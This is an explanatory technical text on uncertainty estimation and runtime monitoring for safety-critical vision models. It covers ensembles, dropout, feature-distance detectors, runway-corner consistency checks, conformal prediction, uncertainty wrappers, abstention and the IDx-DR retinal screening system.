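Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed training several networks for the same task and combining their outputs. They recommend five. Each network starts from different random parameters and goes through the training images in a different order. All five use the full training set, because giving each one its own random sample made the results worse. (A sample of the usual kind, drawn with replacement, contains only about 63% of the distinct images.)

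For a classifier, the software averages the scores. If three networks give the bathtub a score of 0.95 for "car" and the other two give it 0.10, the average is 0.61, which is a much better warning than 0.95. For a position, each of the $M$ networks outputs an estimate $\mu_m$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_m$, and the combined variance is

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m - \mu_*)^2,$$

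where $\mu_*$ is the average estimate. The first term averages the uncertainties that the networks output themselves, which mostly reflect noise and ambiguity in the image. The second measures how much the networks disagree, and engineers use it as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose five networks place a runway corner at pixels 92, 97, 100, 103 and 108, each with a standard deviation of 1 pixel. The average of their variances is 1 and the variance of their predictions is 29.2, so the combined standard deviation is the square root of 30.2, or about 5.5 pixels, compared with 1 pixel for any single network. In a small test with 20 training points on a curve, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that combining networks helped most for inputs far from those points.

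An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much training, storage and computation as one. In the research car of Beemelmanns and colleagues, five passes in a row would take 122 milliseconds, during which the car would travel 1.7 metres at 50 km/h.

The method also misses errors that the networks share. If every runway in the training set has white threshold markings, all five networks may learn to identify runways by white stripes, and may then all classify a pedestrian crossing beside the airfield as a runway. Random starting parameters make the networks differ where the training data don't determine the answer, but they don't correct a bias in the data.

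Monte Carlo dropout, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016, gets a similar spread of outputs from one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, and engineers normally leave all the units on afterwards. In Monte Carlo dropout, the software keeps switching units off during operation, runs the same image through the network perhaps 20 times and measures how much the outputs vary. There is only one network to train and store, but 20 passes would take the research car about half a second.

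Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that dropout amounts to an ensemble whose members share their parameters. The more basic problem, they argue, is that a measure of what a model hasn't learned should depend on the training data, but engineers often choose the share of units to switch off without tuning it to the data, and that choice affects the spread of the predictions. In their tests, separately trained networks did at least as well as dropout. Hodge and colleagues consider both methods insufficient for most safety-critical use at runtime, and suitable only for checks before deployment and for systems with low safety requirements.

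### Measuring the distance from familiar features

Feature-distance detectors need only one pass. As an image goes through the network, a late layer produces a list of numbers $h(x)$, the features from which the network computes its output. After training, engineers record the average features $\mu_c$ for each class $c$ and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the features vary around these averages. During operation, the software computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

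$$D(x) = \min_c \sqrt{(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)}.$$

The matrix scales each difference relative to the usual variation. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An image that is 5 units from the average on the first feature has a distance of 5, which is very unusual, while the same difference on the second feature gives a distance of 0.5. Engineers choose a threshold, such as the distance that 95% of familiar images stay below, and the software raises an alarm when an image exceeds it. Another version measures the distance to the nearest training images. This avoids assuming that the features of each class form a single bell-shaped cloud, but the software has to store and search the features of the training set.

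Measuring distance adds little computation, but it relies on the network's features, which retain information that helped with the training task and may omit the rest. If the network recognises cyclists by two wheels and an upright shape, a pushchair may produce almost the same features, so its distance from the training data will be small. Hodge and colleagues call this a feature gap, where two objects can differ greatly in meaning while sharing much of their texture or shape.

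Networks also commonly become uncertain because of changes that are irrelevant to their task. The review repeats the example of a ground robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A network trained this way often becomes very uncertain when the ceiling is black, although the ceiling's colour has nothing to do with collisions.

### Three different questions

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions that researchers often mix up. Two runtime monitors can disagree about an image without either being faulty, because they check different things. For example, a black ceiling may be unlike a robot's training data, but the robot's outputs may still be fine.

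A software monitor can often use fixed rules and other sensors to check whether an input is inside the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. For a landing aid, satellite navigation can show whether the aircraft is on a normal approach path, so the monitor needn't analyse the picture.

Is the input like the training data? This requires a comparison with the training images, for example of their brightness or contrast.

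During operation, nobody can directly compute whether a particular output is wrong, because that would require the true label. Monitors therefore check the network's internal features or its output for signs of error. Dario and colleagues call inputs that lead to errors "out of model scope" and assess these monitors by how well they predict errors.

In an example from Hodge and colleagues, a Chinese road sign is outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training set may contain too few pictures of it. The model may also fail to learn a third sign that is common in the training set. Rules about where the car may drive would exclude the Chinese sign but wouldn't help with the other two.

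Dario and colleagues argue that a monitor which uses a network's internal features can't distinguish a strange input from a normal one that the network misread. By their definition, ensembles, dropout and feature distances are all ways to detect wrong outputs, though researchers often present them as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. A developer who tests a feature-distance detector on photographs of unusual objects learns how well it finds unusual objects, but not how many of the network's errors it would catch.

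### When nearly all alarms are false

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector raises an alarm for 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones. These rates sound good. For 100,000 inputs, they give the following counts:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or about 2%. In general, the share of real alarms is

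$$P(\text{unfamiliar} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + a\,(1-b)},$$

where $b$ is the share of unfamiliar inputs, $s$ the share of them that the detector catches and $a$ the false-alarm rate. Here that is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.04995), or 0.019. In a test set with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, the same detector would have 95% real alarms, so a developer's test can look excellent and say very little about the road. For half of the alarms to be real on the road, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

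The absence of an alarm is more informative. Only 5 of the 94,910 inputs without one are unfamiliar, or about 1 in 19,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the check.

Whether a 5% false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on what the system does after an alarm. A car could probably increase its following distance slightly each time. But a pilot can't abandon a landing at every alarm, because a camera that takes 30 images a second would produce about three false alarms every two seconds. Engineers could require three alarms in a row before the system reacts. If false alarms were independent, this would cut the rate from 5% to about 0.01%. However, consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a false alarm in one will usually recur in the next. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and lead operators to distrust it.

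### Checking the corners against the runway

The geometric check that Valentin and colleagues added to their 2025 landing system tests whether the runway corners predicted by the network fit the runway's known dimensions. The check doesn't depend on a comparison with the training data.

The network receives a crop of 224 × 224 pixels that contains the runway. In the experiments, a program cut out these crops in place of a separate runway detector, so the tests don't cover cases where the runway is missing from the crop. A standard image network turns the crop into a coarse grid of features. As in the group's 2026 network, the system calculates each runway corner's position as a weighted average of grid positions. The average can fall between cells, so the corner positions have a much finer resolution than the grid.

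With ResNet18, a small standard network, this design had a mean error of 0.80 pixels on the validation images, compared with 1.46 when conventional final layers computed the coordinates. With the larger EfficientNet B5, the errors were 0.50 and 10.59 pixels respectively. All versions processed 30 to 60 images a second on an ordinary laptop.

Each corner has a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, so the network outputs eight numbers. The aircraft's pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. The software finds the best-fitting pose, giving less weight to numbers with large standard deviations, and then calculates where the four real corners would appear from that pose. The differences between these points and the network's corners are the residuals $r_i$, and the test adds up their squares in proportion to the standard deviations $\sigma_i$:

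$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2.$$

Fitting six unknowns to eight numbers leaves two ways for the numbers to be inconsistent with the runway's shape. If the network's errors are independent and normally distributed and its standard deviations are correct, $s$ follows a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom. Its average is 2, and the chance that it exceeds a threshold $t$ is $e^{-t/2}$. A threshold of 9.2 therefore rejects 1% of sound outputs, and a threshold of 23 rejects 1 in 100,000.

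Satellite navigation receivers use the same idea, where it is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver needs signals from four satellites to work out its position and its clock error. If it has signals from more than four, it can check whether the measurements agree, and a faulty satellite will usually make them disagree.

Valentin and colleagues computed $s$ for the validation images, and its distribution closely matched the theory. When they simulated the 184-metre error at the far end of the runway for all of these images, the values of $s$ were clearly separate from the normal ones. This is good evidence that the check catches large errors of that kind. However, the paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and it tests only one type of error at one size.

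The check also depends on calibration. The researchers found their network slightly overconfident and suggest increasing its standard deviations by about 20% for safety-critical use. Without this correction, $s$ would be too large by a factor of 1.44. A threshold set to reject 1% of sound outputs would then reject about 4%, and one set to reject 1 in 100,000 would reject about 1 in 3,000. If the standard deviations are too large instead, $s$ shrinks and more faulty outputs pass. The paper explains both effects correctly but then recommends slight underconfidence to keep the check sensitive, although underconfidence makes it less sensitive.

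There is another reversal in the printed algorithm. It computes the chi-squared probability density at $s$, which for two degrees of freedom is

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-s/2},$$

and rejects the output if $p$ is greater than a threshold $\tau$. But the density is highest when the corners fit perfectly. For $s = 1$ it is 0.30, and for $s = 40$ it is about one in a billion. With $\tau = 0.005$, the printed rule would reject 99% of sound outputs and accept the ones with large residuals. The paper's text describes the opposite rule, rejecting outputs when $s$ is too large, and so does *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*. The inequality is therefore almost certainly a misprint, and it doesn't affect the reported values of $s$, but anyone who implements the algorithm line by line will get a monitor that works backwards.

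Reversing the inequality is enough when there are four corners. With more points, the density is also low when $s$ is very small, so the rule would reject even unusually good fits. Comparing $s$ itself with a threshold is safer.

### Errors that fit the runway's shape

Suppose an airport has two parallel runways of the same length and width, 400 metres apart, and the network marks the corners of the wrong one. The four corners still form a runway of the expected size, so the software finds a pose that fits them, 400 metres to the side of the true pose. The residuals are as small as on a correct approach, and the check accepts the output at any reasonable threshold.

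A loose camera mount could cause a similar problem. With the camera simulated in the protection-levels paper, moving all four corners ten pixels to the right has almost the same effect as turning the aircraft by 0.08 degrees. The fit therefore changes the estimated orientation to match the shift, which barely shows in the residuals.

Valentin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their conclusion. The check gets worse as the errors of the four corners become more correlated, and in the extreme case it can't detect the fault at all. The follow-up paper shows why. For small errors, and after dividing by the standard deviations, the measurements are approximately

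$$z = H\beta + v + f,$$

where $\beta$ is the deviation of the pose from a reference, $H$ describes how changes in the pose move the corners, $v$ is ordinary noise and $f$ is the fault. The residual is

$$r = (I - HH^{\dagger})(v + f).$$

The matrix $HH^{\dagger}$ extracts the part of an error that a change of pose could have produced, and the formula subtracts that part. If the fault has exactly the same effect on the measurements as a change of pose $d$, so that $f = Hd$, it disappears from the residual and shifts the estimated pose by $d$.

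If any fault were possible, no finite bound on the position error could therefore hold. To calculate one, the paper assumes that at most one of the four corners is faulty. Two faulty corners would leave only two good ones, whose four coordinates can't determine six unknowns, so some pairs of errors will always go unnoticed. (The check catches the 184-metre error, which moves both far corners, because that pair of errors doesn't fit any pose.) The paper also assumes that corners fail independently, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, because nobody has measured fault rates for such networks. Even with these assumptions, the bound along the flight path exceeds 700 metres at a distance of 2 kilometres in simulation. It wouldn't cover the parallel runway case, where all four corners are wrong for the same reason.

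If another instrument supplies the aircraft's orientation, only three unknowns remain, and the bound at 2 kilometres falls below 140 metres. The ten-pixel shift would also become detectable, because for the simulated 3-kilometre runway, seen from 1 kilometre away, no sideways movement of the aircraft could explain equal shifts at both ends. Residuals of about seven pixels would remain at the far corners. The wrong runway would still fit, so the system would need an independent position, such as a rough satellite fix, to catch that error.

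### Three monitors on the same runway images

Dario and colleagues tested one simple monitor for each of their three questions. They trained YOLOv5-n, a small, fast detector, to draw a box around the runway, using 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the test images by a strict standard for how closely the box must fit.

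The operational-domain monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and orientation were within the limits for a normal approach. The training-data monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edge detail, and rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images. The model-scope monitor recorded the range of values in the detector's last layer for correct detections, and rejected outputs with values outside that range.

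In the table below, the first three columns of figures are percentages of all test images. The last column follows from them.

| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected | Share of rejected images that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Training data | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Model scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
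| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Together, the three monitors catch nearly half of the detector's errors, which is why Dario and colleagues emphasise that they complement one another. But they also reject 41% of all images. They catch errors on 9.7% of all images, and rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on 8.2%. The detector is still wrong on 18% of the images that all three monitors accept, compared with 20% without any monitor. Only the model-scope monitor clearly did better than chance, catching about twice as many errors as random rejection would have.

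The operational-domain monitor still has a use, because it enforces the conditions under which the developer has promised that the system works. Nobody has vouched for an output outside those conditions, even if it is correct. But the monitor's alarms do not indicate whether an output is wrong, and neither do those of the training-data monitor on these images.

A second test used the same images with artificial brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog or noise, each at three levels. The operational-domain monitor can't respond to any of these, because they don't change the aircraft's position. The training-data monitor now caught most of the errors in many cases, but mainly by rejecting nearly every image. With light noise, the detector was wrong on 32% of the images and the monitor rejected 99.8%. In the strongest fog, the monitor rejected 95%, although the detector was still right on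 71%. With one kind of blur at medium strength, the detector was wrong on 39% of the images and the monitor caught only 6 of those 39 percentage points, presumably because that blur hardly affected the four properties the monitor measures.

The model-scope monitor and the detector both did worst in the strongest noise. The detector was wrong on 82% of these images, and the monitor caught only about 1 in 17 of the errors. The monitor checks values in the detector's last layer, which can evidently stay within their usual range even when noise ruins the detection. Dario and colleagues therefore propose filtering out unusual images first and applying the model-scope monitor to the rest. They conclude that the monitors reject too many good outputs for use in safety-critical systems. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories, so other monitors may do better, but a developer would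 have to show this by counting the errors caught and the good outputs rejected in the same way.

### What the wider research supports

Hodge and colleagues reviewed work on unfamiliar inputs across a system's life, from data collection to operation. They consider detecting these inputs vital to a safe autonomous system but not sufficient, because runtime monitoring should also cover the sensors, the model's outputs and the assumptions behind the safety case. They criticise studies that treat "unfamiliar" as meaning "unsafe", or that present a detector's accuracy as its level of safety. The runway results support this criticism, because the training-data monitor rejected 15% of the images even though the runway detector had handled them correctly.

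According to the review, the hardest cases are inputs that look almost like the training data but mean something else. Detectors are much better at finding inputs that are completely different, so testers learn little about how a road-sign detector will handle a slightly altered sign by showing it photographs of furniture. Large pretrained models are also difficult to test because their huge training sets may already include the supposedly unfamiliar test images.

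The review also found that very few studies report how long their detectors take to run, and even fewer report the worst-case time. This is a serious omission for a landing aid, because a warning is only useful if there is still time to abandon the landing.

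## Prediction sets with a statistical guarantee, and abstention

Conformal prediction makes an output less specific so that it contains the truth at a rate engineers choose in advance, whereas a runtime monitor accepts or rejects the output unchanged. A classifier might report "pedestrian or cyclist" instead of "pedestrian", and a runway detector might draw a larger box. The method provably achieves the chosen rate if the new inputs and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

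### Building a prediction set

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained network and a calibration set of labelled examples that played no part in the training. It also needs a nonconformity score, which measures how badly an answer fits the network's output. For a classifier, a simple choice is

$$s(x, y) = 1 - p_y(x),$$

where $p_y(x)$ is the confidence score that the network gives to class $y$ for image $x$. If the true class is "cyclist" and the network gave it 0.30, the nonconformity score is 0.70.

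Engineers compute this score for the true answer of each of the $n$ calibration examples and sort the results from smallest to largest. For an error rate of $\alpha$, the threshold $\hat{q}$ is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, $k$ is 0.9 × 100, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new image, the software tries every possible answer and outputs all those that score within the threshold:

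$$C(x) = \{\,y : s(x, y) \leq \hat{q}\,\}.$$

If the 90th smallest score is 0.75, the set includes every class with a confidence score of at least 0.25. An image with scores of 0.60 for "pedestrian", 0.30 for "cyclist" and 0.10 for "car" gets the set "pedestrian or cyclist". An image with 0.94 for "pedestrian" gets "pedestrian" alone.

In its simplest justification of the method, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) assumes that the training data are independent of the calibration examples and the new image. If engineers reused training images for calibration, the network would fit those images unusually well, so the scores and the resulting prediction sets would be too small.

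### Why the rate holds

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. Independent random draws from the same source meet this condition. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the proof in a few lines.

Imagine that somebody reveals the true answer for the new image and computes its score. There are now 100 scores. No order is more likely than another, so the new score is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest or any other rank up to the largest. It is among the 90 smallest with a probability of 90%. When it is, at most 89 calibration scores lie below it, so it can't exceed the 90th smallest of them. The true answer then passes the threshold, and the software includes it without knowing that it is the true one. In general, if no two scores are equal,

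$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) = \frac{\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil}{n+1} \geq 1-\alpha.$$

The "+1" accounts for the new example. With ten calibration examples and a 90% target, the formula sets the threshold at the tenth smallest score, and the new score is within it 10 times in 11, or 91%. Without the "+1", the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, which lowers the rate to 9 in 11, or 82%. With fewer than nine examples, $k$ is larger than $n$. The threshold is then infinite, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes, and the set contains every possible answer.

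The guarantee depends on exchangeability, not on the correctness of the model (*Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction*, 2026). An inaccurate network still achieves the chosen rate, but its prediction sets are larger.

### Widening a bounding box

A box has four sides, and each can cut off part of the object. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, measured how far the true runway extended beyond each side of the predicted box:

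$$r = (\hat{x}_{\min} - x_{\min},\ \ \hat{y}_{\min} - y_{\min},\ \ x_{\max} - \hat{x}_{\max},\ \ y_{\max} - \hat{y}_{\max}).$$

The hats mark the predicted coordinates. A first value of 5 means the runway extends 5 pixels past the left side of the box, and a negative value means the runway's left edge lies inside it. Each side gets its own threshold, with a quarter of the permitted error rate. The chance that at least one side fails can't exceed the sum of the four sides' chances of failing, so the whole box's error rate is at most the permitted one.

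With 99 calibration images and an error rate of 10%, each of the four sides may fail 2.5% of the time, so its threshold is the 98th smallest value. If the thresholds are 12 pixels on the left and 9 on the right, a predicted box from pixel 300 to pixel 500 expands to run from 288 to 509. The software moves the top and bottom in the same way. In a second version, the researchers divided the values by the width or height of the predicted box, so that large boxes get wider margins than small ones.

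The conformal experiments used two small, fast detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, which had been trained further on 11,546 synthetic runway images. The experiments were run on 20% of a test set of 2,315 real and synthetic images, with a permitted error rate of 30%.

| Detector and margin | Boxes containing the whole runway (target 70%) | Average margin per side, in pixels | mAP | Conformal mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
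| YOLOv5, no margin | – | – | 96.9 | 0.8 |
| YOLOv5, fixed | 77.1% | 8.8 | 92.7 | 56.9 |
| YOLOv5, proportional | 75.9% | 12.2 | 96.2 | 55.8 |
| YOLOv6, no margin | – | – | 98.1 | 1.3 |
| YOLOv6, fixed | 75.7% | 7.0 | 95.1 | 55.8 |
| YOLOv6, proportional | 73.9% | 9.9 | 96.7 | 52.7 |

Mean average precision (mAP) is the usual measure of a detector. It combines the share of boxes that are correct with the share of objects found, over a range of confidence thresholds. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. Conformal mAP also requires the predicted box to contain the true one completely. The original detectors do very well on ordinary mAP but fail almost entirely on conformal mAP, because a box that is one pixel short on one side no longer counts as correct.

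Containment matters because the next stage of a landing system searches for the runway's corners only inside the box. Zouzou and colleagues note that the position estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than three corners are visible. Widening the boxes greatly improves conformal mAP and slightly lowers ordinary mAP. Ordinary mAP falls more with fixed margins, probably because of distant runways, which have small boxes. Adding nine pixels on either side of a box ten pixels wide almost triples its width.

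All four versions exceeded the target, which the researchers attribute to splitting the error rate among the sides. The sum of the four sides' chances of failure overstates the overall risk when one image fails on several sides. With about 460 images, chance alone would produce differences about as large as those between the versions. The fixed and proportional YOLOv5 versions use the same detector, so the proportional version's larger margins can't be a sign of lower model confidence, although the researchers interpret them that way.

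A 70% target is far too low for landing an aircraft, and stricter targets need much more data. With a quarter of the error rate for each side, the threshold is finite only if

$$n \geq \frac{4}{\alpha} - 1.$$

A permitted error rate of 30% requires at least 13 calibration images, a rate of one in a thousand requires at least 3,999, and a rate of one in a million requires about four million. With fewer images, the only box that meets the target is one that covers the whole image. The guarantee covers only runways that the detector found, because a missed runway has no box to widen.

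### Error bounds that depend on the circumstances

An uncertainty wrapper leaves a model's output unchanged and attaches an upper bound on the probability that the output is wrong. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) separates three sources of uncertainty: the limits of the model, poor input data, and use outside the scope for which the developer trained and validated the model. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes how Kläs and colleagues' wrapper deals with them.

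One part of the wrapper estimates how likely it is that the system is outside its scope. Another uses a decision tree to sort inputs into groups, called leaves, through yes-or-no questions about the circumstances, such as whether it is raining or dark. Engineers count the errors in each leaf on labelled examples and calculate an upper bound on its error rate at a chosen confidence level, because a low error count in a small sample may be luck.

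Suppose a traffic-sign classifier made no errors on 3,000 test images in clear daylight and none on 50 images in rain at night. The highest error probability $u$ compatible with these results at 95% confidence satisfies $(1-u)^n = 0.05$, so

$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

The upper bound on the classifier's error rate is 0.1% in daylight and 5.8% in rain at night. The classifier has made no mistakes in rain at night, but engineers haven't tested it enough there to establish a tighter bound, so the car could drive more cautiously. If there is also a 1% chance that the car is outside its scope, and engineers count every output in that case as wrong, the bound for rain at night rises to 6.8%.

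*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) lists wrappers and conformal prediction as two approaches that offer statistical guarantees from outside the model. It chooses wrappers because its task has only two possible answers and requires a single one. A doctor can use the output "ill, with an error probability of at most 6%", but not a prediction set of "ill or healthy".

However, the bound applies to a whole leaf, not to a single image. If the tree has a question about rain but none about dirt on the lens, images that differ only in lens dirt get the same bound. More questions would separate them but leave fewer examples in each leaf, which would raise the bounds. With 40 leaves at 95% confidence, one or two of the bounds may well be too low by chance. The tree's boundaries are also abrupt, so a slight increase in rain can move an image to another leaf and change its bound from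 0.1% to 5.8%. The 2022 study looks for ways to soften these jumps.

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) evaluates such estimates by splitting the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{variance} - \text{resolution} + \text{unreliability}.$$

The variance depends only on the model's error rate. Resolution measures how far the estimates for individual cases differ from the overall error rate, and unreliability measures how badly they are calibrated. A wrapper with a single leaf can be perfectly calibrated, but its resolution is zero.

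### Where the guarantee stops

The 90% in the example with 99 calibration images is an average over repeated draws of both the calibration set and the new image. Once engineers have collected a calibration set, the system's actual rate is fixed and may be higher or lower than 90%. With 99 independent examples, the rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so roughly one set in six gives a rate below 87%. With about 1,000 examples, the standard deviation falls to 1 point.

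The rate is also an average over all kinds of image, called marginal coverage. Like a low calibration error, it can hide poor results on a subgroup. If one image in ten is taken at night, and the sets contain the truth for 95% of daylight images but only 45% of night images, the overall rate is still 90%. A driver at night would care about conditional coverage, the rate for images like the current one. The runway study's figures combine real and synthetic images, so the rate for real images alone could be lower.

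The simplest fix is to set a separate threshold for each group. This guarantees 90% coverage at night as well as by day if there are enough labelled night images, though the night-time sets will be larger. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) shows that the ordinary method amounts to fitting one constant threshold to the scores. A more flexible version lets the threshold vary with features of the image, so the groups may overlap, but someone still has to choose the features. Statisticians have proved that no method can achieve 90% coverage for every possible image without further assumptions about the data, unless its sets are too large to be useful.

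Changed conditions are a more serious problem because the proof no longer holds. If the calibration images show clear weather and the car drives into fog, the true answers will tend to get worse scores, and the new score is no longer equally likely to have any rank. The rate could then fall to 60%, and the output would not show it. Zouzou and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires test conditions to match those of the calibration set.

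Engineers have several repairs for this, all at a price:

- They can calibrate again under the new conditions, which takes new labelled images.
- They can give more weight to calibration images that resemble the new conditions. This requires a good estimate of how the conditions differ, and it leaves fewer images that count.
- They can widen the sets to cover every change up to a stated size. The sets are then larger even when nothing has changed.
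- They can adjust the threshold during operation whenever a set turns out to have missed the truth. This works for tomorrow's electricity demand, which everyone knows a day later, but a car seldom learns what it really passed.

Video is a problem even if the weather stays the same, because neighbouring frames are so alike that 9,900 frames from 99 landings contain much less information than 9,900 separate landings. As with calibration, a random split of the frames hides this problem, and the rate may be quite different on the next landing. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) extends the theory to data that violate the usual assumption of exchangeability. The guaranteed rate in such results is typically lower, by an amount that depends on how quickly the data points stop resembling one another.

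The engineers can instead treat each landing as one example and give it the score of its worst frame. Whole landings can be exchangeable even though their frames aren't. If the threshold is the 90th smallest score from 99 calibration landings, the sets contain the truth throughout the next landing with 90% probability. The margins will be much wider, and the engineers need 99 labelled landings. But a 90% rate per frame could still mean that one landing in ten is wrong from start to finish, so the per-landing rate would be much more useful to a pilot.

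Finally, a prediction set can satisfy the guarantee and still be useless. A program that outputs every possible class 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise meets a 90% guarantee without looking at the image. A developer who reports the rate should therefore also report how large the sets are. Better scores can make the sets more useful. For example, engineers can scale a box's margins by the network's own standard deviations, so that blurred images get wider margins than clear ones. Zouzou and colleagues recommend combining prediction sets with the network's uncertainty estimates in this way. If the standard deviations don't reflect the actual errors, the sets get larger, but the overall rate still holds.

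### Declining to answer

A system can also abstain, which means that it declines to give an output or hands the case to a person or another system. In the simplest design, it abstains when its confidence score is below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the errors among the cases it answers but leaves more cases for somebody else. An invented system that reads 1,000 eye scans might offer these choices:

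| Scans answered | Scans passed to a doctor | Errors among those answered | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 60 | 6.0% |
| 950 | 50 | 40 | 4.2% |
| 800 | 200 | 14 | 1.8% |
| 500 | 500 | 2 | 0.4% |

Passing the first 50 scans to the doctor removes 20 errors, while passing on the last 300 removes only 12. The clinic's total also depends on the doctor. If the doctor misreads 15 of the 200 scans in the third row, the clinic makes 29 errors, which is still less than half of the original 60. Abstaining is worthwhile only if low-confidence predictions are more likely to be wrong. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, abstaining would leave the error rate at 6% however many scans the doctor received.

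A system can abstain whenever its prediction set contains more than one class, but the 90% rate doesn't carry over to the cases it still answers. Suppose 40 of 100 images get a set containing every class, which always includes the correct one, and the other 60 get a single class. If the overall rate is 90%, all ten errors are among those 60. A car that acted only on single-class sets would be wrong one time in six. Engineers who want a guarantee for the answered cases have to measure the error rate on those cases separately.

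*Deep-learning model achieved high diagnostic performance for diabetic macular edema detection* (Xi, 2026) summarises a recent study by Nguyen and colleagues. Their model looks for swelling in the centre of the retina and flags uncertain cases for a specialist. In a real screening programme, its accuracy, sensitivity and specificity were above 90%.

### IDx-DR, a diagnostic system that can refuse an image

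IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs taken by clinic staff. No doctor reviews the images before the system gives a result. A separate algorithm first checks whether the photographs show the right part of the retina and whether focus, colour and exposure are good enough. If the photographs fail this check, the system reports insufficient quality and the operator can retake them. The system does not abstain when the diagnosis is uncertain, so a sharp photograph with borderline signs of disease still gets a definite answer.

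Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites in the United States. They compared its results with those of an expert reading centre, which used better images. The system identified 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease (sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of the others (specificity), above the targets of 85% and 82.5%. Of the 852 patients with an expert grading, it gave a result for 819 and no result for 33 (4%). About 65% of patients needed only one set of photographs, while others needed up to five retries, and 24% needed eye drops to widen their pupils.

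The accuracy figures exclude the 33 patients without a result, ten of whom had more than mild disease. If a clinic treated a missing result as an all-clear, the system would have found 173 of 208 diseased patients, or 83%, which is below the target. If the clinic instead referred all 33 patients, 183 of the 208 would reach a specialist, or 88%, but the share of healthy patients spared a referral would fall from 90% to 86%. The value of abstention therefore depends on what the clinic does next. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the label to state that a patient without a result should be retested or referred immediately.

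In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which Abràmoff and colleagues describe as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. According to the decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the FDA relied mainly on the trial. It weighed the benefit of earlier detection against the risk of missed disease, and reasoned that the disease progresses slowly and repeat screening gives further chances to find it. In a smaller supporting study, 24 people each had their eyes photographed ten times, with different operators and cameras, and the results agreed in 99.6% of the usable sets.

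The FDA also set conditions for this type of device, including a full description of the algorithm, clinical tests under the expected conditions of use, operator training and a plan for software changes. None of them requires the device to explain an individual result or attach a confidence score to it. The summary mentions that the algorithm looks for signs that specialists use, such as small haemorrhages, but the evidence of accuracy comes from comparing its results with the experts'.

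The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, renamed the product LumineticsCore in March 2023 and still offered it to clinics in August 2026, according to its product page, *LumineticsCore®*. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the company reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it. The FDA's *TPLC* database lists cleared products from two competitors, AEYE Health and Eyenuk, and one adverse-event report for the whole category, from 2025. The low number of reports is weak evidence of safety, because patients may never find out that the software missed their disease.

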